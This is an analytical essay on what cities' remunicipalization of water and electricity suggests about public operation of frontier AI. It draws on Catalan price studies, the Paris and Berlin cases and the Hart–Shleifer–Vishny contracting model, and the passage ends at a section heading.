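# What Cities' Return to Public Water and Power Suggests About Public Operation of Frontier AI

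## Remunicipalization, frontier AI and the forms of public operation

Remunicipalization is the return of a privately run service to local public operation. Water and electricity are the best-known cases, but cities have also taken back refuse collection, buses, social care and the cleaning of public buildings. Local governments have done this more than a thousand times since 2000, mostly in Europe and North America.

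Remunicipalization is the latest in a long series of shifts between private and public operation. Private firms supplied nearly all of the piped water, gas and public transport in the industrial cities of the early 1800s. *Remunicipalization* (McDonald, 2018) traces how local authorities took over these services from mid-century, partly because of cholera and partly because it made little sense for rival companies to lay separate pipes under the same street. Water supply is a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can provide it more cheaply than several could. From the 1980s governments turned to private companies again, and around 2000 some cities began to take services back. Huelva, in southern Spain, privatized its water in 1925, took it back in 1958 and privatized it again in 2010.

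Governments now face a related choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building and running them. A few private companies do most of that work. A government that wants more say can provide models or computing capacity itself, or it can leave the work to private developers and regulate them. Nobody has long experience of either approach with AI, but cities have it with water and power, and enough of them have switched from private to public operation for economists to measure what changed. How much of this evidence applies to AI depends a good deal on what the cities took back.

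### What counts as remunicipalization

Researchers and campaigners use the word "remunicipalization" loosely, which affects counts of how often it happens. *Re-municipalization of public services* (Clifton, Warner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2017 report from the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organization in Amsterdam. The report's headline figure was 835 "(re)municipalizations", but 143 of those were municipalizations rather than remunicipalizations.

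Municipalization is the creation of a new public service, or the first public takeover of one that had always been private. Cumbers, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Remunicipalisation and the prospects for more equitable place-based development*, count 144 American cases in telecommunications. In 140 of them, towns set up new public enterprises because private broadband was patchy or absent. McDonald's example of a first takeover is Missoula, Montana, where the city took over a water service in 2017 that had never been public. Nationalization transfers a service to the national government instead of a city.

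Corporatization is a legal form in which the government owns a company that runs the service and has its own management and accounts. Clifton and colleagues point out that a city may set up such a company as a step back towards public control or to prepare it for sale, so it is hard to tell from corporatization alone which way a city is moving. Remunicipalization does usually result in corporatization, however. Clifton and colleagues discuss a review of 25 articles in which most of the services came back as city-owned companies rather than town hall departments.

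Many cities also kept ownership of their water networks. Under a concession, a private company runs a public service for a fixed number of years, often using assets the city still owns. In Spain, a water concession can last up to 25 years. Bel and Bühler (2026) note in *Taking Back Control of Urban Water Distribution* that municipalities in Catalonia almost always keep ownership of the network. When the contract ends, a Catalan town therefore does not have to buy the network. It takes over the staff, billing and repairs, and becomes responsible for proposing tariffs.

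Countries differ in how much of the system private companies own. In England and Wales, private companies own the water networks as well as running them, so a city that wanted public water would have no concession due to expire. German electricity is an intermediate case. The city grants a company the right to run wires under its streets for a set period, the company usually owns the wires, and whoever wins the right next has to buy them. Cumbers and colleagues describe German privatization in the 1990s as franchising, in contrast to Britain, where the state sold off whole sectors.

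### How often cities have done it

Most of the counts come from Public Futures, a database that the Transnational Institute and the University of Glasgow run with trade unions and other partners. In *Extent and dynamics of the remunicipalisation of public services*, Albalate, Bel and Reeves kept only the database's cases in which a municipality, or several acting together, recovered a service from a private operator, which left 1,052 cases for 2000 to 2023.

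| Country | All sectors | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 257 | 21 | 175 |
| France | 168 | 116 | 3 |
| Spain | 117 | 39 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 105 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 91 | 75 | 5 |
| All countries | 1,052 | 333 | 208 |

Water is the largest sector, with just under a third of all cases. Germany accounts for 84 percent of the energy cases, so findings about energy remunicipalization mostly describe Germany. The water cases are less concentrated, but France, the United States and Spain still account for more than two thirds of them.

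The yearly number of remunicipalizations rose from 6 in 2000 to 25 in 2008, then jumped to 44 in 2009 and peaked at 105 in 2016. By 2023 it was down to 8. Albalate and colleagues attribute the rise to the financial crisis, which strained the companies that held concessions and weakened faith in private solutions generally. Cumbers and colleagues attribute the fall to the timing of contracts. German cities had signed many private energy contracts in the 1990s, and 90 percent of the country's energy remunicipalizations came between 2009 and 2017, as those contracts ran out. This can't fully explain the fall, since by a rough calculation German energy made up less than a quarter of all cases in those years. Late reporting may also depress the most recent figures a little. Albalate and colleagues still think the decline is real, and call remunicipalization "more of a hype than a trend".

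The Public Futures database is known to be incomplete. Volunteers, many of them from campaigning networks, submit the cases, and Cumbers and colleagues, who work closely with the database, warn against using it for advanced statistics. Spain had at least 75 water remunicipalizations between 2000 and 2020, but the database lists 39, a few of which cover several towns at once. A much larger total of 1,824 cases, as of January 2025, is also in circulation. It consists of 1,105 local returns from private operation, 605 municipalizations, 69 renationalizations and 45 services that communities run themselves.

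None of these counts is given as a share of all municipalities. Bel and Bühler give shares for water, covering roughly the last 15 years. In Catalonia, 4.3 percent of municipalities took their water service back, compared with 0.5 percent in Spain as a whole, 0.4 percent in the United States, 0.3 percent in France and 0.2 percent in Germany.

These shares are small partly because most of the municipalities counted had no private operator to remove, or had one in the middle of a long contract. Among Catalan municipalities with private management, almost 10 percent dropped it. The shares also count every municipality equally, so Paris, which took its water back in 2010, counts the same as a village. Even so, remunicipalization has not displaced private water anywhere on this list. Private companies ran the service in 42.4 percent of Catalan municipalities in 2024, down from 45.2 percent in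 2017, according to the University of Barcelona's *Water returns to local councils* (2026). Worldwide, private water was still growing well into the remunicipalization years. McDonald cites an estimate that private corporations served 14 percent of the world's population in 2012, up from 5 percent in 2000.

### Pragmatism or politics

Public Futures also records why cities acted. In the cases up to 2022, the most common main motive was cost reduction, at 26 percent, while democratic or public control came third, at 16 percent. Cumbers and colleagues used the larger 2025 collection, which includes new services as well as returned ones. They found that poor service quality was the most common motive, at 44 percent, followed by cost reduction. A loose category of "policy objectives" accounted for 24 percent and democratic control for 23 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent,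 so a case can have several motives. Cost reduction was a more common motive than democratic control in both sets of figures.

Scholars have disagreed for a decade about how to interpret remunicipalization. Some see it as ordinary contract management, in which a city tries a private operator, is disappointed, and takes the work back. Others see it as a political project to reclaim public services from the market.

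The large surveys support the pragmatic reading. In a 2017 survey of 2,296 American local governments, which Clifton and colleagues summarize, professional management distinguished the governments that had brought services back in-house, while political interests, unionization and fiscal stress did not. The governments that reversed contracts also studied privatization and worked to make it succeed. American reversals peaked at 18 percent of local service delivery between 1997 and 2002, then settled at 10 to 11 percent, about the same as the rate of new contracting out, which looks like ongoing movement in both directions.

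Case studies give a more political picture, but researchers tend to choose the most political cases. McDonald, who is sympathetic to the movement, concedes that progressive examples get most of the attention. He sorts water remunicipalizations into five ideological types: autocratic state capitalism, market managerialism, social democracy, anti-capitalism and autonomism. Some cities did not want to remunicipalize. Hamilton, in Canada, tried to renew a private water contract in 2004, found no company willing to bid on its terms, and took over the service against the inclinations of its own elected officials. In Hungary, as Cumbers and colleagues recount, Viktor Orbán used local and national takeovers for a nationalist program that had little to do with democratic control of services.

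Cumbers and colleagues object that pragmatism also involves politics, because high prices and bad service fall hardest on the poor. That is fair, and a questionnaire sent to city managers can easily miss a citizens' campaign. Albalate and colleagues report that political motives outweighed economic ones in interviews with French transport officials. But the same officials named the end of the operator's contract as a trigger in every case. Whatever a city's reasons, it usually acted when a contract ran out, on a service it already knew well.

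### Models, weights and compute

Companies built frontier AI, and no government has ever run it and then handed it to a private operator. Knowing what it consists of helps show what a government could take over or build.

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input (a question, an image, a file of code) into an output. In training, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of errors. In later rounds, the developer rewards good answers and completed tasks. Training a frontier model takes months and a great many specialized chips, and the company has to pay for this before it has anything to sell.

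Running the model is a separate job. Each request sends the user's input through the weights, which takes chips and electricity, so the cost grows with use. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights for that purpose, while others guard them as their most valuable property. Water pipes last for decades, but a copy of a frontier model ages fast, because "frontier" is a relative term and a model that leads today may be well behind in a year.

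Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run AI models. AI developers often rent it from other companies. So owning the infrastructure and running the service can be separate, as with water pipes, but AI has more parts to divide. One company may own the data center, another the weights, and a third may sell the finished service to the public.

### What public operation of AI could mean

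Public operation means that a government body or government-owned company runs a service itself, whether or not private firms also offer it. For AI, this could take several forms, which a government could combine.

The most drastic form of public operation is to take over a developer, including its weights, its staff and its decisions about what to train and release. This would be nationalization of a business that had always been private, although people sometimes compare it to remunicipalization. Missoula is a closer precedent than Paris, because there would be no concession to expire and no network that the public already owned. The government would have to acquire everything and persuade researchers to stay, since they are free to leave.

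A government could instead hold shares in a developer. Its influence would depend on the size of the stake and the company's rules. In Wolfhagen, a small German town whose electricity utility Cumbers and colleagues studied, a citizens' cooperative owns a quarter of the utility's capital and fills two of the nine seats on its supervisory board. The cooperative gets information and a say in decisions, but it can't settle a vote alone. A minority stake in an AI company would therefore not amount to public operation in the sense above. A majority stake could, and the company would then resemble a corporatized utility.

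Running public models means a public body offers its own AI service. It could train a model from scratch, or take published weights and run them on machines it controls, which costs far less but leaves the basic design to someone else. If private developers remain free to compete, this is a public option. The nearest utility parallel is a municipalization such as that in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where private providers stayed in business after the city built its own high-speed broadband network in 2009.

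Finally, a government could run public compute. It would own data centers and decide who gets time on them and on what conditions, while universities, agencies or companies built the models. Several governments already do this on some scale. The arrangement resembles a Catalan town's water concession, in which the town owns the network and someone else runs the service. It also has the same weakness, because owning the hardware does not by itself give the owner control over how the service behaves.

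Under licensing, the main alternative, models and compute stay in private hands, but a developer must get official permission before training or releasing a model, and the government can withdraw that permission.

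## Costs and prices after cities took utilities back

Cities that took services back often said they wanted to save money. Water bills are a poor guide to whether they succeeded, because bills depend on more than the operator's spending. The production cost is what the operator spends on staff, energy, repairs and new pipes. The price is what customers pay per cubic meter. The household bill is that price times the amount of water used, plus any other charges on the same invoice. Parisians paid an average of €3.33 per cubic meter in 2016, but only €1.07 of that was for drinking water, according to the regional public auditors' report *L'alimentation en eau potable à Paris* (CRC Île-de-France, 2017). The rest went on sewage treatment, taxes and levies. A 10 percent cut in the price of drinking water would therefore have taken about 3 percent off the bill.

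A city can also cut the price without cutting its costs. It can pay part of the cost out of general taxes, borrow to cover the gap, or put off replacing old pipes and leave that expense to future customers. Cities sometimes charge more than the service costs instead, and spend the difference on something else.

Prices also depend on how much water people use. Bel and Bühler express this as p = c(q)(1 + m), where p is the price per cubic meter, c(q) is the average cost of supplying q cubic meters, and m is the operator's markup. The average cost falls as q rises because most of the cost of a water service is fixed; a pipe costs about the same however much water flows through it. If households save water, the price has to go up to cover the same pipes, even if the service is run as well as before.

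### Catalan water prices, 2013 to 2024

The best evidence on prices comes from Catalonia. Bel and Bühler obtained official water prices for 436 municipalities there and surveyed local officials to confirm which towns had taken back their water service and when.

Bel and Bühler used difference-in-differences, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of drought, energy costs and regulation, which change prices everywhere. They measured how much the price changed in towns that took their water back, then subtracted the change over the same years in towns that kept a private operator. If the price rose by 6 cents in the first group and 10 cents in the second, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 4 cents, even though customers in both groups paid more. The method assumes that prices in the two groups would have moved in parallel if no town had taken its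 water back.

The timing of contracts makes this easier to believe, because Catalan water contracts often run for 20 to 30 years and their expiry dates are usually unrelated to the current council. Bel and Bühler also found that none of party strength, population, age, education or drought predicted when towns remunicipalized, though with so few takeovers the check could easily miss a moderate link. Expiry also only lets a council take over, and councils that do so may differ from those that don't.

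Complete prices from 2013 exist only for municipalities with more than 5,000 inhabitants. The long sample therefore has only 12 municipalities that remunicipalized and 116 that stayed private. The short sample starts in 2017 and also includes smaller municipalities. It has 23 that remunicipalized and 330 that stayed private. The table shows the estimated effects in cents per cubic meter, with standard errors in parentheses. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

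| | Larger towns, 2013–2024 | All sizes, 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, simple comparison | −4.0 (3.6) | −1.3 (1.8) |
| Takeover, adjusted for differences between towns | −3.5 (1.7) | +0.2 (2.6) |
| Takeover, treating its timing as random | −3.7 (2.1) | −0.9 (2.1) |
| Contract expiry without a takeover | −3.0 (1.5) | −1.9 (0.8) |

In the larger towns, the three estimates of the reduction after a takeover are close to 4 cents. Shifting or grouping the takeover dates to keep more towns in the calculation raises the estimate to about 6 cents. Bel and Bühler summarize the effect as a reduction of 3 to 6 cents. They found no measurable effect in the short sample and conclude that small municipalities did not benefit. The short sample also covers fewer years, so town size may not fully explain the difference.

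These savings are small for a household. The prices are for a family of three that uses 12 cubic meters of water a month, or 144 a year. At the average starting price of €1.17 per cubic meter in the towns that stayed private, this family's supply charge is about €168 a year. A reduction of 3.7 cents per cubic meter saves it about €5.30 a year, and a reduction of 6 cents would save less than €9. Water use did not measurably change after takeovers, so higher use did not offset these savings.

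With only 12 takeovers in the long sample, a single town can change the result. Terrassa, an industrial city near Barcelona, took its water back in 2018 and raised the price abruptly in 2024, by 40 percent according to an El Nacional headline that Bel and Bühler cite. Defenders of the takeover mostly blamed changes in the city's contracts with upstream water suppliers. The adjusted estimate excludes Terrassa because no privately served town in the sample is similar enough for a fair match. The random-timing estimate also excludes it and relies almost entirely on towns that switched in 2022 and 2023, which leaves little time for prices to rise again. The simple comparison includes Terrassa, and the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

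Bel and Bühler put Terrassa back into the random-timing estimate by treating it as if it had switched in 2014, and then in 2022. Both versions gave reductions of about 6 cents, which is somewhat reassuring, although moving a takeover by four years is a big change to the data. They acknowledge they cannot yet tell whether Terrassa is a special case or whether larger towns get a few years of lower prices followed by a steep rise.

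The results also do not show that public operators had lower costs. A price can fall because the operator became more efficient or stopped paying dividends, but also because the council subsidized the service or the operator invested less, and the Catalan data do not distinguish among these causes.

### When the contract expires but the operator stays

Prices also fell in towns that never took their water back. Bel and Bühler excluded the remunicipalized towns and compared towns where a private contract expired with towns where it did not. Expiry lowered the price by 2 to 3 cents in both the short and long samples. The price fell only after the contract expired, which suggests that companies offered lower prices to win the next one. They may have had room to cut prices, because there are signs that prices in the larger towns had risen unusually fast eight to ten years before expiry.

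In the larger towns, a takeover lowered the price by 3.5 cents on the adjusted estimate, and expiry alone lowered it by 3.0 cents. The half-cent difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. A tough renegotiation may well have given these towns most of what public operation did.

Still, the possibility of a takeover may have made the renegotiation tough. One company, AGBAR, runs the service in almost 80 percent of the Catalan municipalities with private management, so competition from other bidders was probably weak. Bel and Bühler are cautious about crediting the threat of a takeover, because a council that has invited bids has already decided against taking the service over. Any threat would have to work informally, before the council decides.

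French officials saw the effect of the threat more directly. CRC Île-de-France cites a survey by the national competition and consumer authority of about fifty water contracts that came up for renewal. The existing operator kept the contract about 85 percent of the time, and large rivals sometimes did not bid for work they could have done. Yet the new prices were about 26 percent lower for equivalent services. The authority thought councils seemed to have won the better terms by arguing that they could return to public operation. Unlike the Catalan estimate, the 26 percent figure has no comparison group, so some of the drop may reflect other changes in those years.

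### Subsidies and debt behind low public prices

Bel and Bühler say the earlier study closest to theirs is one by Albalate, Bel and three colleagues. That study covers 136 Spanish municipalities that changed operator between 2003 and 2020, 52 by remunicipalizing and 84 by privatizing. The five economists compared these two groups and left out towns that kept the same operator.

Prices rose both in the towns that remunicipalized and in those that privatized. In 2021 euros, the average monthly charge for 12 cubic meters of water went from €10.30 in the year before remunicipalization to €11.30 four years after it. In the towns that privatized, it went from €8.85 to €11.17. The increase after remunicipalization was still smaller when the economists controlled for starting prices, region and local politics. But the difference disappeared when they excluded 17 municipalities where water had been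 abnormally cheap beforehand, 13 of which had privatized.

One plausible reason prices jump after privatization is that some councils had been subsidizing water and privatized partly to end the subsidy. Customers then start to pay the full cost through their bills, but the same households were already paying some of it through their taxes. Comparing prices alone would count this as a failure of privatization. Selection also affects comparisons of cities that returned to public operation, since councils were more likely to take water back where it was already expensive.

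Debt, like a subsidy, can make public water look less expensive than it is. *Does Contracting for the Provision of Public Services Decrease Prices?* found that French towns with private operators charged more on average between 1998 and 2008. It found a similar pattern among towns that switched, though those results vary a good deal with the years chosen. In *The 'hidden costs' of water provision*, Porcher added unusually detailed financial data, including the debts of each water service. Private prices were again higher on average, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for hidden costs, mainly the debt that customers of public services will have to repay later.

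### Whether public operators cost more to run

Economists have compared the costs of public and private operators for decades and have usually found little difference. Bel and Bühler cite a 2010 meta-regression by Bel, Fageda and Warner on water and waste collection, which pooled estimates from many earlier studies and looked for what explained their disagreements. It found no general cost advantage for private production. A public or private operator could still do much better in a particular city, but a council has no reason to expect savings just from changing the owner.

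Germany provides most of the evidence on energy. In *Remunicipalization, Corporatization, and Outsourcing*, Stiel (2023) studied 2,325 municipally owned utilities between 2003 and 2014. She tested whether their productivity, meaning how much they produce from a given amount of labor and other inputs, fell as governments gained control through larger shareholdings or stronger rights on the board. The economic theory known as public choice predicts that it would, because politicians have their own aims and little incentive to save money. Stiel found no support for this prediction. She also found that utilities became more productive when managers outsourced some of the work, especially services. A city can therefore own a utility outright and still gain from outsourcing.

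All the utilities Stiel studied were at least partly owned by municipalities, so her results are about degrees of public control. Other German studies compare public and private firms directly. In *No Differences in Efficiency Between Public and Private Utilities*, Cullmann, Nieswand and colleagues (2016) reached that conclusion for energy companies across the country. Stiel, Cullmann and Nieswand (2020) found that ownership had no detectable effect on productivity in electricity retailing between 2003 and 2012. *Productive Efficiency and Ownership When Market Restructuring Affects Production Technologies* reports the same result for local electricity grids between 2006 and 2012. Several of these studies share authors, so they are not entirely independent. But they cover different parts of the industry, and none found the inefficiency that critics of public ownership expected.

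If costs are about the same and prices sometimes fall, the money for the price cuts has to come from somewhere other than cost savings. Audits of individual cities can trace that money better than large samples can.

### The Paris price cut

Campaigners for public water cite Paris more often than any other example, and companies have commissioned their own reports on it. The regional auditors are a better source because they examined the accounts of the public operator and its neighbors and criticized both.

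Until 2009 three companies ran different parts of the Paris water service. The city replaced them with a single public body, Eau de Paris, which took over distribution on January 1, 2010, and cut the price by 8 percent in 2011. The regional audit office, CRC Île-de-France, compared Paris with two suburban groups of municipalities that used private operators, the larger of which, Sedif, covers much of the Paris suburbs. In 2014 water cost €1.18 per cubic meter in Paris and €1.48 at Sedif. The auditors asked both to break down their costs in the same way.

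| Euros per cubic meter, 2014 | Paris (public operator) | Sedif (private operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Supervision of the service | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Investment | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Private operator's pay and head-office charges | none | 0.10 |
| Interest | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.18 | 1.48 |

The totals are rounded. Paris counts much of its supervision under operation, so adding those two lines together gives a fairer comparison. The sums are 81 cents in Paris and 83 cents at Sedif, so running costs are almost the same. Lower investment in Paris accounts for half of the 30-cent gap. Some of this reflects the city's network. Paris is dense, its pipes are short for the number of people they serve, and most of them run through galleries that workers can walk along, which makes them cheaper to maintain. Another third of the gap is the private operator's pay and head-office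 charges, which most clearly come from the choice of operator.

Eau de Paris also saves €15 to €16 million a year because it pays neither corporate income tax nor the main local business tax on its water service. The auditors calculated that without the exemptions it would have had to charge about 10 cents more per cubic meter. The saving is what Eau de Paris would owe as a taxed company, so it cannot simply be added to the items in the table. The exemptions make water cheaper for Parisians but leave other public budgets with less money.

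The city also took money out of the water service by charging Eau de Paris more than €13 million a year (7.5 cents per cubic meter) in fees that the auditors considered abnormally high. For five years the city's fee for laying pipes under public land was 80 times the legal maximum. Water customers were in effect helping to fund the city's general budget, so on this item the price overstated the cost of supplying water.

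Eau de Paris also inherited a network that the previous operators had largely depreciated. Depreciation took up 10 percent of its water revenue in 2014, compared with about 31 percent at Sedif. The changeover brought one-off expenses of nearly €30 million, which Eau de Paris partly covered with the margins the operators used to earn, the tax savings and the lower depreciation.

The price later rose from its 2011 level. Parisians had been using less water for 25 years, and the city's inspectorate, Inspection générale de la Ville de Paris, thought in *Audit du train de vie d'Eau de Paris* (2013) that an increase would be hard to avoid. By 2015 the operator's surplus had fallen by more than half, and in January 2017 it raised the price to help pay for investment. Between January 2010 and January 2017, the price fell by 2.6 percent overall, from €1.225 to €1.193.

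The suburbs kept their private operators and cut prices by much more. Sedif's price fell by 21 percent over the same seven years, to €1.37. The other group, on the Gennevilliers peninsula, cut its price by 24 percent under a new contract in 2015 and by 19 percent over the whole period, to €1.32. Paris was still the cheapest of the three, but the gap between its price and Sedif's had shrunk considerably. Both suburban groups had started from higher prices, so they had more room to cut. Paris may also have given them more bargaining power by showing that a large city could do without a private operator. The auditors do not test that idea, but it is consistent with the national survey of contract renewals.

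### The Berlin price cut

Germany's federal competition authority ordered Berlin's water price cut, although the city also appears on lists of those where public water brought prices down. The authority required the utility, Berliner Wasserbetriebe, to reduce its revenue from drinking water by 18 percent for 2012 and by an average of 17 percent for 2013 to 2015, compared with 2011 (Bundeskartellamt 2012). This was worth about €254 million to customers.

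The city already owned a majority of the utility, 50.1 percent, while the utility was overcharging residents. The energy company RWE and the water company Veolia owned 24.95 percent each, as PYMNTS's *BWB ordered to cut water prices for years of overcharging customers* (2012) reported.

The Bundeskartellamt had opened the case in March 2010. It requested data from all 38 German cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants and chose Hamburg, Munich and Cologne for comparison because their supply conditions were similar to Berlin's. It allowed for Berlin's extra costs of repairing the former East Berlin's water system after reunification, but still found the city's revenue per cubic meter too high. The utility appealed, and a court in Düsseldorf upheld the order. In a later settlement, the utility agreed to extend the price cuts to 2018, a further reduction of €185 million. In return, the Bundeskartellamt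 agreed not to order refunds of the excessive prices charged from 2009 to 2011, according to its *Measures to lower water prices in Berlin extended for three more years* (2014).

KPMG's *Remunicipalisation of Water Utilities*, a review on the website of the British water companies' trade association, also treats the Berlin price cut as unrelated to remunicipalization. The association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it. The review also describes Atlanta, where prices rose substantially after the city took back its water system and had to pay for overdue investment.

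Public utilities can come under the same scrutiny. The Bundeskartellamt's *Commitment by Stadtwerke Mainz to reduce water prices* describes how the municipal utility in Mainz agreed to lower its water prices after a similar review. The authority could act in Berlin because the utility there charged prices under private law. German lawyers have debated whether a city could avoid this control by taking the service back and charging official fees instead. If it could, remunicipalization might remove the check that lowered prices in Berlin.

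### Which savings a public AI operator could expect

The savings in these cases came mainly from removing the private operator's margin and paying less tax. In Paris, lower investment and an inherited network also kept prices down, while cheaper public borrowing, another common argument for public ownership, mattered little. An AI operator has different costs, mainly chips, energy and specialist pay, so some of these savings would not apply.

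In the Paris suburbs in 2014, private operators' pay and head-office charges made up about 7 percent of the price of water at Sedif and 12 percent on the Gennevilliers peninsula. A public AI operator would avoid a private developer's equivalent margin, but it would still pay the chipmakers' margins and, if it rented data centers, their owners' margins too. If a private developer is using investors' money to sell its service below cost, there is no margin to save, and a public operator would need a subsidy to match the price.

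Governments can usually borrow at lower interest rates than companies can, but this helps most with things that last a long time. Suppose a government borrows at 4 percent and a company at 7 percent, and each repays its loan in equal yearly installments over the life of what it bought. For pipes that last 50 years, the government's yearly payment is about 36 percent lower. For chips that need replacing after four years, it is only about 7 percent lower, because little of each payment is interest. Lenders also charge governments less partly because taxpayers will cover the losses if a project fails, so the lower rate is not entirely a saving. In Paris, where the public operator had little debt, interest explained only 2 cents of the 30-cent gap with Sedif.

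A tax exemption would lower the price of a public AI service, as it did for Paris water. Parisians gained partly at the expense of the national treasury. If the national government owned the AI operator, it would lose the tax that the operator saved, so public finances as a whole would be no better off. The exemption could still give the operator an advantage over private competitors, which would make its prices a misleading guide to its efficiency.

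Paris also received equipment that earlier customers had paid for. The closest equivalent in AI is a model with published weights, which saves a public body the cost of training, but only while the model is good enough for the job.

Public ownership of frontier AI would probably do little to reduce wage costs. When Eau de Paris put staff from different companies on a common pay scale, its wage bill grew by an extra 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year. AI researchers can move between employers more easily than a city can replace its water engineers. A public operator could save on their pay only by offering less than private labs do, at the risk of losing them.

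The Catalan and French contracts suggest that governments can also save by bargaining. A government that buys AI services could get a better price when a contract ends if it had a public service it could plausibly use instead. But the water companies made their concessions in markets with very little competition. If several AI developers already compete hard for government contracts, a public alternative would lower prices less.

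## Quality that a contract cannot specify

A lower price is worth less if the service gets worse. A city can write some parts of quality into a water contract, such as a minimum pressure, a limit on bacteria or a deadline for answering complaints, and fine an operator that falls short. Other parts are harder to specify. Late in a contract, an operator may know that a pump is wearing out and leave it for whoever runs the service next. The city's engineers may notice but be unable to prove in court that the company broke any clause. Economists call this non-contractible quality, meaning aspects of a service that matter but that nobody can write into a contract or rule and enforce in court.

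Quality that a contract cannot specify is one of the main reasons to think ownership matters. Hart argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (2003) that a government able to write a complete contract would not need to own an electricity company or a prison, because the contract could require whatever the government wanted. Real contracts have gaps, and the owner decides what happens in them, a power known as residual control rights.

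### The Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the choice between a private contractor and a public employee. The model was designed with prisons in mind but can describe other services that a government buys or regulates. In the model, a manager runs a facility and contracts with the government to provide a basic service at a fixed price. The contract is vague enough that the manager can change how the facility works without breaching it.

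The manager can put effort into cutting costs or into improving quality. Cost-cutting effort, e, saves c(e) but also lowers quality by b(e), measured in money. A prison manager might hire cheaper guards, for example. Quality effort, i, raises quality by β(i), after subtracting whatever the improvement costs to run. This might be a new rehabilitation program. The effort itself costs the manager e + i, so the total gain over the basic service is

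c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

The manager and the government can both see these amounts, but neither can prove them to a court. They therefore bargain over each change after the manager thinks of it, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split any gain equally.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving, while the public bears the loss of quality. But the government won't pay extra for an improvement it hasn't agreed to buy, so the owner has to negotiate a deal and gets half of the gain, β(i).

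A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change. The government considers the harm to quality before it approves a cut, so the manager has no reason to look for cuts that do more harm than good. But the government can also take a manager's idea and hire someone else to carry it out. In the model, λ is the share of the gain that depends on keeping the original manager, and the manager gets half of that share. An irreplaceable manager (λ = 1) therefore gets half of the whole gain, while a fully replaceable one (λ = 0) gets nothing and has no reason to come up with ideas.

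Managers add effort until their gain from one more unit equals its cost, which is 1. In the conditions below, c′(e) is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′(e) and β′(i) are the corresponding changes in quality.

| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private ownership | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

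Private owners cut costs too much because their condition leaves out the harm to quality, b′(e). They also put too little effort into improvements because they get only half of the benefit. Public managers put too little effort into both cost cutting and improvements. They put less effort into improvements than private owners do, unless the managers are irreplaceable, in which case the efforts are equal.

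It matters who holds the residual control rights, not who owns the building. Hart and colleagues note that a company with the right to run a government-owned prison for a fixed number of years holds the residual control rights for that period. The same is true of a company with a water concession.

### A worked example

Suppose that c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = θc(e) and β(i) = 4√i. Here θ is the harm to quality for each unit of money saved. If θ is 0.25, a cut that saves €100 does €25 worth of damage. (Hart and colleagues assume that the damage grows at least in proportion to effort. It grows more slowly here, but each case still has a single solution.)

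A private owner puts effort into cutting costs until one more unit saves only 1. That saving is 2/√e, so e = 4, which lowers costs by 8 and quality by 8θ. The owner puts effort into quality until half the benefit of one more unit, 1/√i, equals 1, so i = 1 and improvements add 4. After subtracting 5 for effort, the surplus above the basic service is 8 − 8θ + 4 − 5 = 7 − 8θ.

For a public manager, the same steps give e = λ²(1 − θ)² and i = λ². The surplus is (4λ − λ²)((1 − θ)² + 1).

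| Harm per unit saved (θ) | Ideal | Private owner | Public manager, λ = 1 | Public manager, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

If the manager is irreplaceable, public ownership is better once θ exceeds 1/3, but if λ = 0.5, θ must exceed about 0.63. Harmful cost-cutting therefore doesn't justify public ownership by itself, because public managers also need enough incentive to do their jobs well.

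Better quality is not enough to justify taking a service back either. When θ and λ are both 0.5, the public service is 1.5 above the basic level of quality, while the private service is exactly at that level. But the private owner cuts costs by 8 and the public manager by only 1. The surplus is 3.0 under private ownership and about 2.2 under public ownership, so a city that took this service back would lose overall.

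Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, though they acknowledge that it can, for instance if a contractor fails to train prison guards. In the example, θ would then be above 1. A government owner would refuse all such cuts, so the surplus would come entirely from improvements. The private owner would keep cutting, and the surplus would fall below −1. Public ownership would then be better even if the public manager had no incentive to do anything.

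### Competition and the type of service

The model has one supplier and one buyer, neither of whom can go elsewhere, and competition changes the result. If customers can choose among many suppliers and judge quality for themselves, a company that lets quality slip has to charge less, so it bears the harm that the private owner in the model ignores. Hart and colleagues show that in the extreme case, with perfect competition at every level of quality, private supply is ideal and public supply is worse.

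They therefore favor private companies for refuse collection, where a cheaper crew does little damage, and for weapons, where innovation matters a great deal and the government can require a weapon to pass specified tests. Prisons are a harder case. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions, but most required a prison to have a written policy without specifying its contents. Its mandatory standard on the use of force allowed force "only as a last resort", which leaves much to the guards' judgment.

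The strongest cases for public operation are the police and the armed forces. If a private company owned a country's nuclear weapons under contract, it could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid more. A general could try something similar, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. Hart and colleagues argue that the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private company, and by then it "might be too late".

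Water falls somewhere between refuse collection and prisons. Households can't switch to another network, and although they notice brown water or low pressure, they don't notice a trace of lead or a main that will burst in ten years. But laboratories can test water cheaply, so a city can write much of what matters most for health into a contract.

### Leaks, investment and child mortality

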